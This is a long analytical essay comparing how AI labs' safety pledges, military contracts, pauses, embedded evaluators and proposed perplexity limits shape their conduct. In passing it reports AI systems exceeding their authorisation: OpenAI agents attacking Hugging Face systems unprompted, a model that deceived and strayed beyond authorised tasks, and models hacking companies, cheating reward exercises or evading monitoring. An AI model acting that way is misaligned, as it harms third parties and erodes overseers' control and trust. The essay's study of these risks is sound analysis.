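The companies' work was consistent with their statements. In June and July 2025, the US Department of Defense awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Critics quoted by The Decoder objected to Anthropic's partnership with Palantir, a data company that helps US immigration authorities track migrants.

Two of the companies had already loosened their rules. Google published its AI principles in 2018 after thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, which used Google's AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, according to Quartz. The principles included a promise not to "design or deploy AI" for weapons, according to Neowin's *Google no longer promises to refrain from using AI in military weaponry*. Google dropped that promise when it revised the principles in February 2025. The Washington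 Times (2025) reported that OpenAI had removed its bans on military work and weapons development in 2024, although OpenAI's October 2024 statement still prohibited using its technology to develop weapons.

Anthropic kept two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the department, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic remove them and, as Tom's Hardware reported, threatened to cancel the $200 million contract. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and to invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to comply, according to TechRadar. Amodei refused on 26 February, a day before the deadline, writing "These threats do not change our position" in a statement quoted by CoinGeek.

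President Trump then announced that Anthropic would be removed from all federal systems, and Hegseth announced the supply chain designation. Anthropic said in a follow-up statement that military decisions belong to the military and that it objected only to the two broad uses. According to daily.dev's summary, Amodei expected the designation to affect customers only where they used Claude directly in work for the department, and he promised to keep supplying the armed forces during any transition.

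The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic will accept serious costs for a principle. A month earlier, Amodei had publicly called mass domestic surveillance a "bright red line" and urged great caution with autonomous weapons, and he kept both positions under pressure. The dispute had been going on for months, so he may have written those passages with it in mind. The contract was small compared with what Anthropic was raising from investors, but the designation threatened far more business, and Anthropic couldn't have known how investors would react.

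However, the dispute was about how the government could use Claude, not how fast Anthropic would improve it, and a company could win such a dispute without slowing its capabilities work. Amodei began his refusal by affirming the "existential importance of using AI", as quoted by PC Gamer. His objection to autonomous weapons was partly about safety in the sense used here, because he considered current models too unreliable for them, and Anthropic had offered to help make such weapons more reliable.

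The Pentagon announced an agreement with OpenAI at about the same time. According to Feedbagel's *OpenAI's National Security Guardrails*, OpenAI described it as covering classified systems, with safety red lines and legal protections. The agreement therefore put some limits on the department's use, but it also shows that one lab's refusal does little to restrain a customer that can turn to another. OpenAI gave up nothing comparable to what Anthropic risked.

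OpenAI later published a fuller policy, *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), and described its new principles as "an evolution in our approach". The policy comes close to Bostrom's idea when it singles out cyber defence and biological security as areas where AI can give defenders an advantage. Selling AI for those purposes could speed up protection, but the sales also help pay for the next frontier model.

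### Replaced, added or there from the start?

OpenAI largely replaced the safety case with the security case in its appeals to the American government. In 2018 it had promised to leave a late-stage race if a careful rival was ahead, but by 2025 it was asking the government to help it win. The first principle of its programme for other countries was to "extend and maintain our technology leadership". This is hard to combine with the Charter's promise, which depended on how careful a rival was, because the security case would rule out a Chinese project however careful it was. OpenAI still named safety as one of the four values guiding its security work, and "Our principles" allows for waiting until safety problems have solutions.

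Anthropic added national security to its argument early. *Core views* focused on safety research in 2023, but that July Amodei told a Senate subcommittee that America should secure its chip supply chain to keep its lead. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz found Amodei's January 2026 essay "entirely consistent with his previous statements and work". Anthropic's warnings about China were most detailed in 2026, when its requests for testing and transparency also became stronger.

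Anthropic kept its safety argument for building frontier models, but adding a national security argument still weakened its case for not advancing them. In 2023 it didn't want to speed up AI capabilities, and its supporters expected it to stay slightly behind the frontier. A company that wants democracies to scale AI quickly and stay well ahead doesn't have that reason to hold back. Commercial success also weakened the case for holding back, and it's impossible to tell from the documents which mattered more.

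Google loosened a restriction on military use when it revised its principles. In the same announcement, it also extended its safety framework to cover AI systems that deliberately undermine human control.

A lab that wants a lead in order to gain time could say how many months are enough and what it would do with any beyond that. Anthropic has specified the lead it wants America to have, but in these statements none of the three labs, Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, said at what point it would start using a lead to gain time.

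## Developers whose strategies make no safety-first promise

If wanting safety to advance faster than capabilities changes how a lab behaves, labs that never adopted that aim should behave differently. Six developers allow a rough comparison: Meta, Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI), the French company Mistral, and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. Most of them discuss safety to some extent, but their statements of purpose put other goals first.

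### What they put first

When Musk launched xAI in July 2023, he said its goal was to understand the true nature of the universe. He argued that a curious, truth-seeking AI would be safe because it would find humanity too interesting to destroy. On this theory safety is a by-product of capability, so a lab has little reason to do separate safety work. The theory is also weak, because people often harm what they find interesting, as when they dissect mice to study them.

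Mistral emphasises open models and European independence from American suppliers. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told the *New York Times* in 2024 that he didn't believe in AGI, and a company that doesn't expect AGI has no reason to promise that safety will be ready before it. DeepSeek and Alibaba both expect AGI. DeepSeek describes its aim as unravelling the mystery of AGI, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, has defended publishing models openly as part of the company's culture. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a step towards superintelligence. He wanted the company's open Qwen models to become the operating system of the AI era.

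Moonshot AI's stated aim is "open frontier intelligence". In *Kimi K3* (2026), the July post launching its largest model, the company said that for nine of the past twelve months no open model had been larger than its own. The post reported no safety tests. The company warned of "excessive proactiveness", meaning that K3 may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf, but treated this as a usability problem and advised customers to put stricter limits in their instructions.

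### Meta's balance of power

Meta has the most fully argued alternative to a safety-first promise. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, campaigned for open models in 2024, but *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’* (Nolan, 2025) reported a more cautious tone in July 2025. Zuckerberg had written in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that the company would have to be careful about what it made open. By August 2026 he was arguing for wide access again, proposing "balance of power as the foundation of safety" in Meta's 6,500-word letter *The Future is for Everyone*.

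Zuckerberg thinks developers could not align a single benevolent superintelligence however long they took, because people's values conflict and no system could serve them all. He would rather give everyone superintelligence and let people check one another. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win cases they ought to lose, but he expects the courts would be fairer than they are now if everyone had one. Similarly, a single owner of superhuman hacking ability could break into almost anything, while wide access would help people find and fix security flaws.

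The argument is strongest for hacking, if defenders fix flaws at least as fast as attackers find them. Zuckerberg expects defenders to have more computing power. The argument is much weaker for biology, because owning an AI with a virologist's expertise doesn't protect a household from somebody else's virus, and Zuckerberg admits that history offers few precedents for judging that risk. Sharing superintelligence widely also helps only if each system obeys its owner, which alignment researchers are still trying to ensure. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, asked what makes Meta think anyone could control something so much more capable. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, report that Aguirre pointed to recent incidents in which AI models, including one of Meta's, had hacked other companies.

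Meta rejects the half of Bostrom's idea that calls for slowing dangerous technology. Zuckerberg warned against any policy that slows American releases "even by a month" (quoted in Axios, *Zuckerberg*, 2026). But he accepts much of the other half, which calls for speeding up protective technology. He proposed that frontier labs commit engineers to securing critical infrastructure, and that they give the government unfinished versions of new models so it can start fixing flaws before training ends. These measures would give defenders a head start without requiring any lab to slow down.

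Meta also has a threshold policy, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. Under it, a model is "high" risk if releasing it could substantially contribute to a catastrophe through hacking, chemical or biological weapons, or loss of control. Meta may release such a model only with safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. At the "critical" level, Meta must also contain the risk before developing the model further. According to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), the model reached the high threshold before safeguards were applied, and Meta released it after concluding that the safeguards had reduced the risk enough.

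Meta's written policy is hard to distinguish from OpenAI's. One of its loss-of-control scenarios is that new abilities emerge faster than the company can evaluate them, which is close to the worry behind OpenAI's ratio of safety to capability progress. Meta also wrote in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) that as its AI becomes more capable, "our protections keep pace". This is a weaker promise than saying that protections will advance faster than capabilities. The policy also has a loophole, since at the critical level Meta promises to protect a model's weights only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable".

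### Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Safe Superintelligence

Concern about AGI at Google DeepMind predates OpenAI. In 2011, Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, called AI his number one risk for the century. But Google usually says it will be "bold and responsible", without saying whether progress or caution takes priority when they conflict. The company has a Frontier Safety Framework but has also loosened its principles on military use.

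In November 2025 Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, announced a programme to build "humanist superintelligence" that would stay under human control, and said he didn't see it as a race to AGI. Microsoft had published a threshold policy that February. Until then, it had influenced the frontier mostly by paying for OpenAI's models. Its 2019 contract with OpenAI also let it veto mergers, which weakened OpenAI's promise to stop and assist.

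Safe Superintelligence made a stronger promise than any of these companies. Ilya Sutskever founded it with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024, a month after he left OpenAI. They planned to advance capabilities "as fast as possible while making sure our safety always remains ahead". Taken literally, that promise is stricter than OpenAI's hope for a rising ratio, because the company would have to stop advancing capabilities whenever its safety work stalled. The founders also planned to sell nothing until they had built a safe superintelligence, so that customers couldn't hurry them.

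Outsiders can check very little of this. By the end of 2025 the company had raised about $3 billion but had released no model, threshold policy or test results, so nobody outside could tell how capable or safe its systems were, or whether safety was ahead of capability. The lack of a product shows that it had kept to its commercial plan, and a company that launches nothing gives rivals less reason to hurry. But safety methods that it keeps to itself can't make other labs safer. Gross left for Meta in 2025, and the company's plan has also become less fixed. Sutskever said that November that he had come to see more value in releasing AI gradually.

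### Conduct compared

The table compares the six developers with Google DeepMind and the two labs that have made safety-first statements. Its examples are illustrative because practice varies by model.

| Developer | Published threshold policy | Safety report at release | Outside testing | Systems delayed or withheld for safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Since 2023 | Usually | Government institutes and METR | GPT-2, the first Claude, Mythos, some training of Astra |
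| Google DeepMind | Since 2024 | Three weeks late for Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | AISI and private evaluators | Imagen, an image generator (2022) |
| Meta | Since 2025 | Published for Muse Spark (2026) | Apollo Research, a private evaluator | Voicebox, a speech generator (2023) |
| xAI | Since 2025 | About six weeks late for Grok 4 (2025) | Private firms, after release | None known |
| Mistral | Promised one in 2024 | Short section on guardrails for Mistral 7B (2023) | A private firm, after release | None known |
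| DeepSeek | None known | Eight months late for R1 (2025) | US government | None known |
| Alibaba | None known | Short section for Qwen2 (2024) | US government, on political slant | None known |
| Moonshot | None known | Hacking results for K3.1 Pro (2026) | UK and US governments | None known, but it removed some hacking ability |

The labs with safety-first statements published threshold policies earlier and have usually reported on safety more promptly. More importantly, as the last column shows, only Anthropic and OpenAI are known to have held back models that could have earned a lot of money. Imagen and Voicebox were research projects, so withholding them cost Google and Meta no sales, just as withholding GPT-2 cost OpenAI none. This difference is some evidence that the safety aim affects conduct when restraint is expensive.

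Google DeepMind and Meta have more in common with Anthropic and OpenAI than with DeepSeek, so a safety-first promise is a poor predictor of most of what the table covers. The Safety Index supports this, since it gave Google DeepMind the same overall grade as OpenAI.

### How Moonshot trimmed a model's hacking ability

Three months after launching K3 without reporting any safety tests, Moonshot deliberately made its successor worse at hacking. K3 had been mediocre at hacking. UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested it in July, before its weights were public, and published their results in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall, against an average of 76.2 per cent for leading American models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

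The successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is K3 with much more training by reinforcement learning. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, gives the fullest account of what Moonshot did:

1. It noticed that the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws rose steadily as it added training.
2. It traced the rise to two sources, which were security material in the general training data and security tasks among the reinforcement learning exercises.
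3. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding work.
4. It compared the result with a version that it had trained without the removals. Both had to exploit recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. They received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of their choice.

The version with the security material solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks. The released version, whose weights Moonshot promised to publish by 4 November, solved 81 per cent. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that K3 had solved 33.3 per cent. Removing the material therefore cancelled about a sixth of the gain over K3, or 9.5 of 57.2 points. The effect looks larger when measured by failures, which doubled from 9.5 to 19 per cent.

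The loss still changed the model's rank among open models. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which is also open, solved 85.7 per cent of the same test. K3.1 Pro is a slightly worse tool for attackers than V4.1-Flash, but it would have been a better one without Moonshot's removals. This matters because an attacker who can choose any open model gains less from the release of one that is second-best.

*Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that Moonshot aimed to keep its open models from advancing "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This resembles the rule that some of Anthropic's early supporters thought they had heard, except that it covers only one skill and Moonshot put it in writing. It also has a similar weakness, because Moonshot's restraint depends on other companies' progress. Moonshot justified releasing K3.1 Pro partly by saying that it was behind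 closed models that had been public for at least three months. As closed models improve, the same reasoning would let Moonshot release models that are ever better at hacking.

Moonshot had several possible motives. A company can't recall published weights or monitor how people use them, so an open developer has to rely heavily on what it leaves out of training, even though others can try to put it back. A week before the launch, China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware. Moonshot must have chosen its training data well before then, though it may have known the proposal was coming. Washington was also putting pressure on Moonshot, having accused it of using banned chips and, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable.

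The removals don't seem to have weakened Moonshot's model much. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a score of 65.7 per cent on a test of coding agents, against 66.4 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how much Moonshot would sacrifice for safety, but it shows that a lab can give up some dangerous ability without any doctrine about safety and capabilities. Moonshot published the figures with and without the safeguard, and Maier suggests asking other developers for the same comparison.

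### What the comparison can't show

The developers differ in much more than their promises. Most of the six are behind the frontier, so they rarely have to decide whether to release the first model with a dangerous ability. AISI found that recent open models, including DeepSeek's V4-Pro, hacked about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*). A developer that is behind the frontier has fewer new dangerous abilities to withhold, and can reasonably argue that withholding them would achieve less.

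Market position matters too. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot had to stop accepting subscribers three days after unveiling K3 because it lacked computing power. Publishing the weights lets companies with more chips run the model, so openness suits Moonshot's circumstances as well as its stated ideals. Unlike a small developer, Meta can pay for a large safety staff out of its advertising business.

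These developers are also subject to different laws. California has required large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026, so Meta would have needed one that year regardless of its views on alignment. Mistral has to comply with the European Union's AI Act. China's chatbot rules have focused more on the content of answers, including political content, than on catastrophic risks.

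Developers that promise to put safety first and those that don't also influence each other. If Meta adopted a threshold policy because Anthropic had one, their resemblance is a success for the Race to the Top and doesn't show that Anthropic's promise made no difference. If Anthropic and OpenAI made the race faster, they may also share responsibility for late safety reports at xAI and DeepSeek. Comparing one lab's conduct before and after it changed a promise avoids some of these problems, because the lab's size, home country and much of its staff stay the same.

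## Slowing development: pauses, delays and common limits

For years AI labs mostly ignored the half of Bostrom's idea of differential technological development that calls for slowing dangerous technology. In January 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called a substantial slowdown in AI "fundamentally untenable", but on 12 September he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which calls for one. OpenAI had paused some of its training a few weeks earlier, and by December both companies had delayed models and proposed industry-wide limits. Each company can therefore be compared before and after it changed position.

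### Pacing and halting

Amodei distinguishes pacing from a halt. Under pacing, companies keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard each one, and outside evaluators confirm that they have done so.

A halt and a slower pace can delay a dangerous system by the same amount. If the system is 24 months away at full speed, labs could stop for six months and then resume, or work at 80 per cent of full speed throughout. Either way, it arrives after 30 months. But during an early halt, safety researchers spend the extra six months on the models that already exist. At 80 per cent of full speed, they get a quarter more time with every generation, including the last ones before the dangerous system. The slower pace is better if researchers learn the most from the most capable models, as Anthropic has argued. But a halt is easier to check, because an inspector can see that a training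 run has stopped but can hardly tell 80 per cent of full speed from 100.

Amodei thinks that spending even an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He also wants to give the public time to decide how society should use AI.

### Why 2023 was too early and 2026 was not

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models. Amodei still thinks the idea made little sense then, because nobody could have used the time well. Models at that point couldn't act coherently in the world and weren't capable of much deception or hacking. He compares studying their alignment to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong.

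He has a point about alignment experiments, but Anthropic itself found useful work to do on small models in 2023. The argument is even weaker for the other uses of time. Legislators didn't need more capable models to start writing rules for testing them, and the labs could have secured their research environments before they had agents that could break out of them.

Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind. One is that AI progress has become much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps build the next generation of AI. He thinks that if this *recursive self-improvement* continues unchecked, it could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. The other is the Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI's agents attacked systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was small, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned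 group of more capable agents could take over the entire internet.

The second reason was new, but Anthropic had anticipated the first in *Core views*, which warned that AI might speed up AI research. Anthropic could therefore have decided years earlier how it would respond. Its staff may also have influenced the timing. *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026) notes that employees had warned that same week that AI's current course could lead to human extinction.

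### What the companies did

| 2026 | Act | Length | Cost to the company | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Part of security work that brought "great cost and delays" | OpenAI |
| August | OpenAI put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold | Until it had more evidence of alignment | Delay to its most ambitious training | OpenAI |
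| September | OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its top models | Not specified | "a real competitive cost" | OpenAI |
| September | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October | Replaced by GPT-6.2 Astra in November | A missed launch | Anyone could see that it didn't come out, but not why |
| September onwards | Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators | Continuing | Less secrecy | The evaluators |
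| 30 November | Anthropic announced a delay to its next pretraining run | Six weeks | A later successor | The evaluators, if they can see its training plans |

In August, after the break-in, OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then approved each kind of work separately and moved safety and alignment research into the new, more secure environments first. This was differential development on a small scale, because some capabilities research had to wait while safety research resumed. When the Superalignment team had earlier asked for chips, the priority was reversed and safety research had to wait.

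On 7 August, OpenAI added restrictions for Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks later, on 3 September. On 6 September, its chief scientist, Pachocki, wrote in *An Alien Mind* that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* found this odd coming from the head of research at the company shipping fastest.

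OpenAI clearly gave something up by pausing in August, but the pause is only modest evidence that the safety aim constrained the company. Any business whose software had just broken into another firm would want to stop and fix the problem, if only to avoid being sued. OpenAI did go further than such a business needed to by keeping its largest run on hold to wait for evidence of alignment as well as better security. But it didn't say how much evidence would be enough, so outsiders can't tell whether it will resume too early.

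Less is known about the September pause. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) takes its description of the pause's cost from Altman and Brockman's essay of 30 November, and notes that the essay names no outside verifier. Even if the pause was expensive, it is weak evidence because it has no exact dates and nobody else observed it.

The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is OpenAI's best evidence that it will delay a model for safety reasons. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) reports that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it showed more deception and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. A purely commercial company might also withhold a product that deceives its customers. But unlike GPT-2, Astra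 was a nearly finished commercial model with a planned release date, in a market where rivals launch something every few weeks.

### Six weeks in a fast year

All the delays of known length were short, but a few weeks matter more than they used to. At METR's rate of doubling every 3.6 months, time horizons grow by about 9 per cent in two weeks and 30 per cent in six. With a six-week delay, the best model can do 27-hour tasks instead of 35-hour ones. Six weeks hardly helps safety researchers who need eight years for a sequence of experiments, but it is long enough to finish a round of tests or repair a monitoring system.

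Anthropic's delay also began from a strong position. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese AI news site 机器之心, describes three unreleased Anthropic models that appear in data the company published on 4 December. They date from August, September and November, and the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the best model Anthropic had released. Anthropic therefore built a much more capable model in the weeks after Amodei asked the industry to slow down. This is compatible with pacing, which permits progress, and Anthropic might have moved faster without it. But the company waited until it had that model before delaying the next one.

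Neither company has shown that it would accept a long delay while a rival caught up. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", a stronger promise than Anthropic's current threshold policy contains. He stated no conditions for it, though, and explained in the same essay that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. Pachocki doubts that greatly accelerating this research is the right collective choice, but OpenAI is accelerating it anyway, on reasoning close to what Bostrom parodied in 2014.

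### Embedded evaluators

Amodei's plan has three steps: placing outside evaluators in each company, coordination among democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. The evaluators come from organisations such as METR and have ongoing access similar to an employee's. They check whether the company follows its own safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training processes and its finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

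Puel calls Anthropic's unilateral measures modest, and embedded evaluators don't slow development by themselves. But evaluators could fix the main weakness in almost every promise that labs have made about speed, which is that outsiders can't check whether the lab kept it. An evaluator who can read the training schedule can tell whether a six-week delay happened, and whether the staff and chips went to safety research or to preparing a larger run.

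The arrangement's value depends on what the evaluators may say in public. If a company can withhold the evaluators' evidence, as Anthropic did with key parts of METR's October assessment, the evaluators are asking the public to trust them instead of the company. They also can't order anyone to stop, because they have only an agreement with Anthropic, whereas a bank supervisor is backed by a regulator with legal powers.

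By November, Amodei reported that the evaluators had started work. He added that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence had advocated similar steps across the industry. Altman described the accord as an agreement by the labs to establish standards and best practices for safer systems. Such standards do not specify how capable a model may become before its developer has to wait. OpenAI's next proposal addressed this question.

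### A limit on how well a model predicts text

On 22 November, Pachocki (2026) proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that labs measure their progress by *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Most of a model's training is *pretraining*, in which it learns to predict the next *token*, a word or piece of a word. A model that predicts better has usually learned more about what the text describes.

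To calculate log-perplexity, one takes the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, takes the natural logarithm, reverses the sign and averages the results. Here are two models predicting the same three tokens:

| | Probability given to each correct token | Minus the logarithm of each | Average (log-perplexity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 80%, 50%, 10% | 0.22, 0.69, 2.30 | 1.07 |
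| Stronger model | 90%, 60%, 20% | 0.11, 0.51, 1.61 | 0.74 |

A perfect predictor would score 0. Perplexity itself is *e* raised to the power of this average, so the weaker model has a perplexity of 2.9 and the stronger one 2.1. The stronger model is roughly as uncertain as somebody choosing between two equally likely tokens. Researchers also call log-perplexity *pretraining loss*.

OpenAI has tracked the measure privately since at least 2019. For models from GPT-3.5 onwards, it used some of its own code, which it kept out of their training. The last column below converts Pachocki's figures into the typical (geometric mean) probability that a model gives the correct token.

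| Stage | Log-perplexity | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Models begin to solve open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

An increase of ten percentage points thus separates an early chatbot from a system that does original mathematics. Pachocki doesn't know what the next few points will bring, and suspects that nobody is testing for it yet. He therefore wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. They would promise not to cross each limit until people could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning, which is becoming less reliable.

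This agreement is the closest any lab has come to Bostrom's original proposal, because it requires the protective technology to come before the dangerous one. It also avoids having to measure safety and capabilities in the same unit. Each has its own scale, and the agreement links a level of capability to a level of safety.

Such a limit would have to come soon to matter. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. At the newer rate, log-perplexity takes five or six months to fall from 0.76 to the window. Yet Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, points out that Pachocki doesn't say where the first limit should be or when it should start.

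OpenAI gave something up by publishing the figures, because they show competitors how much progress it has made. But a lab gives up very little by proposing a limit before anyone has set the number.

### Do the labs' scores mean the same thing?

Log-perplexity is an average per token, and companies divide text into tokens differently. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) objects that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which makes Anthropic's models look closer to any fixed limit.

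Two models can do equally well on a passage, each with a total score of 90, but have different scores per token. If one company splits the passage into 100 tokens, its model scores 0.90 per token, about the same as GPT-4. If the other splits it into 130, its model scores 0.69, which is already in Pachocki's window. OpenAI staff replied that this would be easy to adjust for, and they are right, since the total can be divided by the number of characters instead of tokens.

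The choice of test material is a bigger difficulty. On 4 December, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki by publishing the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that readers can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights, because each company tests its model on its own code. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*) think a third party could easily make one test for everybody. The third party would need to keep the test secret, because a model that has seen the answers predicts them very well.

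### Ability that the score misses

Kaplan's main objection is harder to fix. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning to make a model better at tasks such as mathematics and programming, and log-perplexity ignores this stage. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) gives Kaplan's figures, which compare OpenAI's models using Anthropic's internal index of general capability:

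| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | lower than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | roughly the same as GPT-4o | 149 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also observes that OpenAI's pretraining scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. If labs had agreed in 2023 not to go much below GPT-4's score, they could still have built nearly everything OpenAI released until the end of 2025, including its first reasoning models.

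In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much a limit on pretraining would slow progress. Among reasoning models with published weights, those with the same perplexity still became more capable over time, at about 52 per cent of the speed of the best such models (plausible range 35 to 75 per cent). If this also holds for closed frontier models, a year's progress would take about 23 months under a limit. Ivanov treats this slowdown as the most a limit could achieve, because companies that couldn't improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

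Kaplan expects them to put it into reinforcement learning, which he thinks "may be a more dangerous path". This kind of training rewards a model for results, so a badly designed exercise can teach it to cheat. Anthropic has thousands of these exercises, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. The objection is serious, but it also applies to Anthropic's own six-week delay, which covers pretraining. Unless Anthropic also limits later training, it can spend those weeks improving the November model through reinforcement learning.

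### Cheating, and progress in waiting

A company could also make its model's score worse on purpose. Larsen and colleagues give the absurd example of a model that never writes the letter Z. The first Z in the test would make its perplexity infinite, even if the model were extremely capable. Auditors would catch that but could miss subtler changes to the training data, and Kaplan thinks such changes could let a company avoid the limit at almost no cost. Davidmanheim still considers perplexity harder to manipulate than most of the alternatives. He is probably right about honest mistakes and weak incentives to cheat, but a company would have a strong incentive if avoiding the limit were worth billions of dollars.

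A further problem is *overhang*, meaning progress that companies have made but aren't yet using. Researchers can keep finding better training methods while a limit forbids them to train a better model. If the limit ends or somebody breaks it, capabilities could jump to roughly where they would have been anyway. Someone who stole the unused methods could also use them immediately. For these reasons, Zach Stein-Perlman, who started the list of safety papers that the Future of Life Institute uses, would rather limit computing power than the abilities of finished models.

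Larsen and colleagues accept most of these objections but still support the proposal. They argue that even a temporary limit gives time for research that has to proceed in steps, and that labs could add rules on reinforcement learning and unused methods later. Their argument is persuasive as long as the limit doesn't replace those rules. A lab that kept its log-perplexity above 0.70 while automating its research could truthfully claim to follow the industry's safety standard.

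Kaplan wants to track three other things alongside loss: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) likewise proposes tracking how much of model development AI does and whether people are getting better at monitoring AI. These indicators measure the danger more directly than loss does, but they are harder to define, and the company being measured knows most about all of them. Anthropic had a commercial reason to object to a score that makes its models look closer to the limit, but its case is still convincing because Kaplan's best examples are OpenAI's models.

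### Voluntary limits or laws

In *People must remain in control of the future*, their essay of 30 November, Altman and Brockman want labs to agree on limits and put safeguards in place before each step up. Amodei wants Congress to decide. The second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, also from November, outlines a law with five elements:

- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators
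- speed limits that prevent full recursive self-improvement
- pacing of the frontier as a whole

The first three would let outsiders find out what a company is doing, and the last two would restrict what it does. Amodei's outline is therefore more demanding than the OpenAI essay, which names no outside verifier or government overseer. Under OpenAI's plan, a company would calculate its own score and judge whether its own monitoring was good enough to proceed.

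OpenAI's position is less settled than the comparison suggests. In September, Pachocki asked for "widely mandated safety bars" that auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce, a position closer to Amodei's than to Altman and Brockman's. Pachocki is also willing, at least in principle, to name a stopping point in advance, while Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". The best rule would combine a numerical limit published in advance, as Pachocki proposes, with checks by outsiders, as Amodei proposes.

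A company risks little by asking for a law it doubts will pass, so the voluntary actions are stronger evidence. Anthropic's use of evaluators is the most useful of these, because OpenAI has described its own pauses in some detail but has given outsiders fewer ways to confirm them.

### The antitrust problem

Competition law normally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they offer, and in a joint slowdown, labs would be agreeing to offer worse models than they could. Amodei acknowledged in September that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult and need government support. He asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

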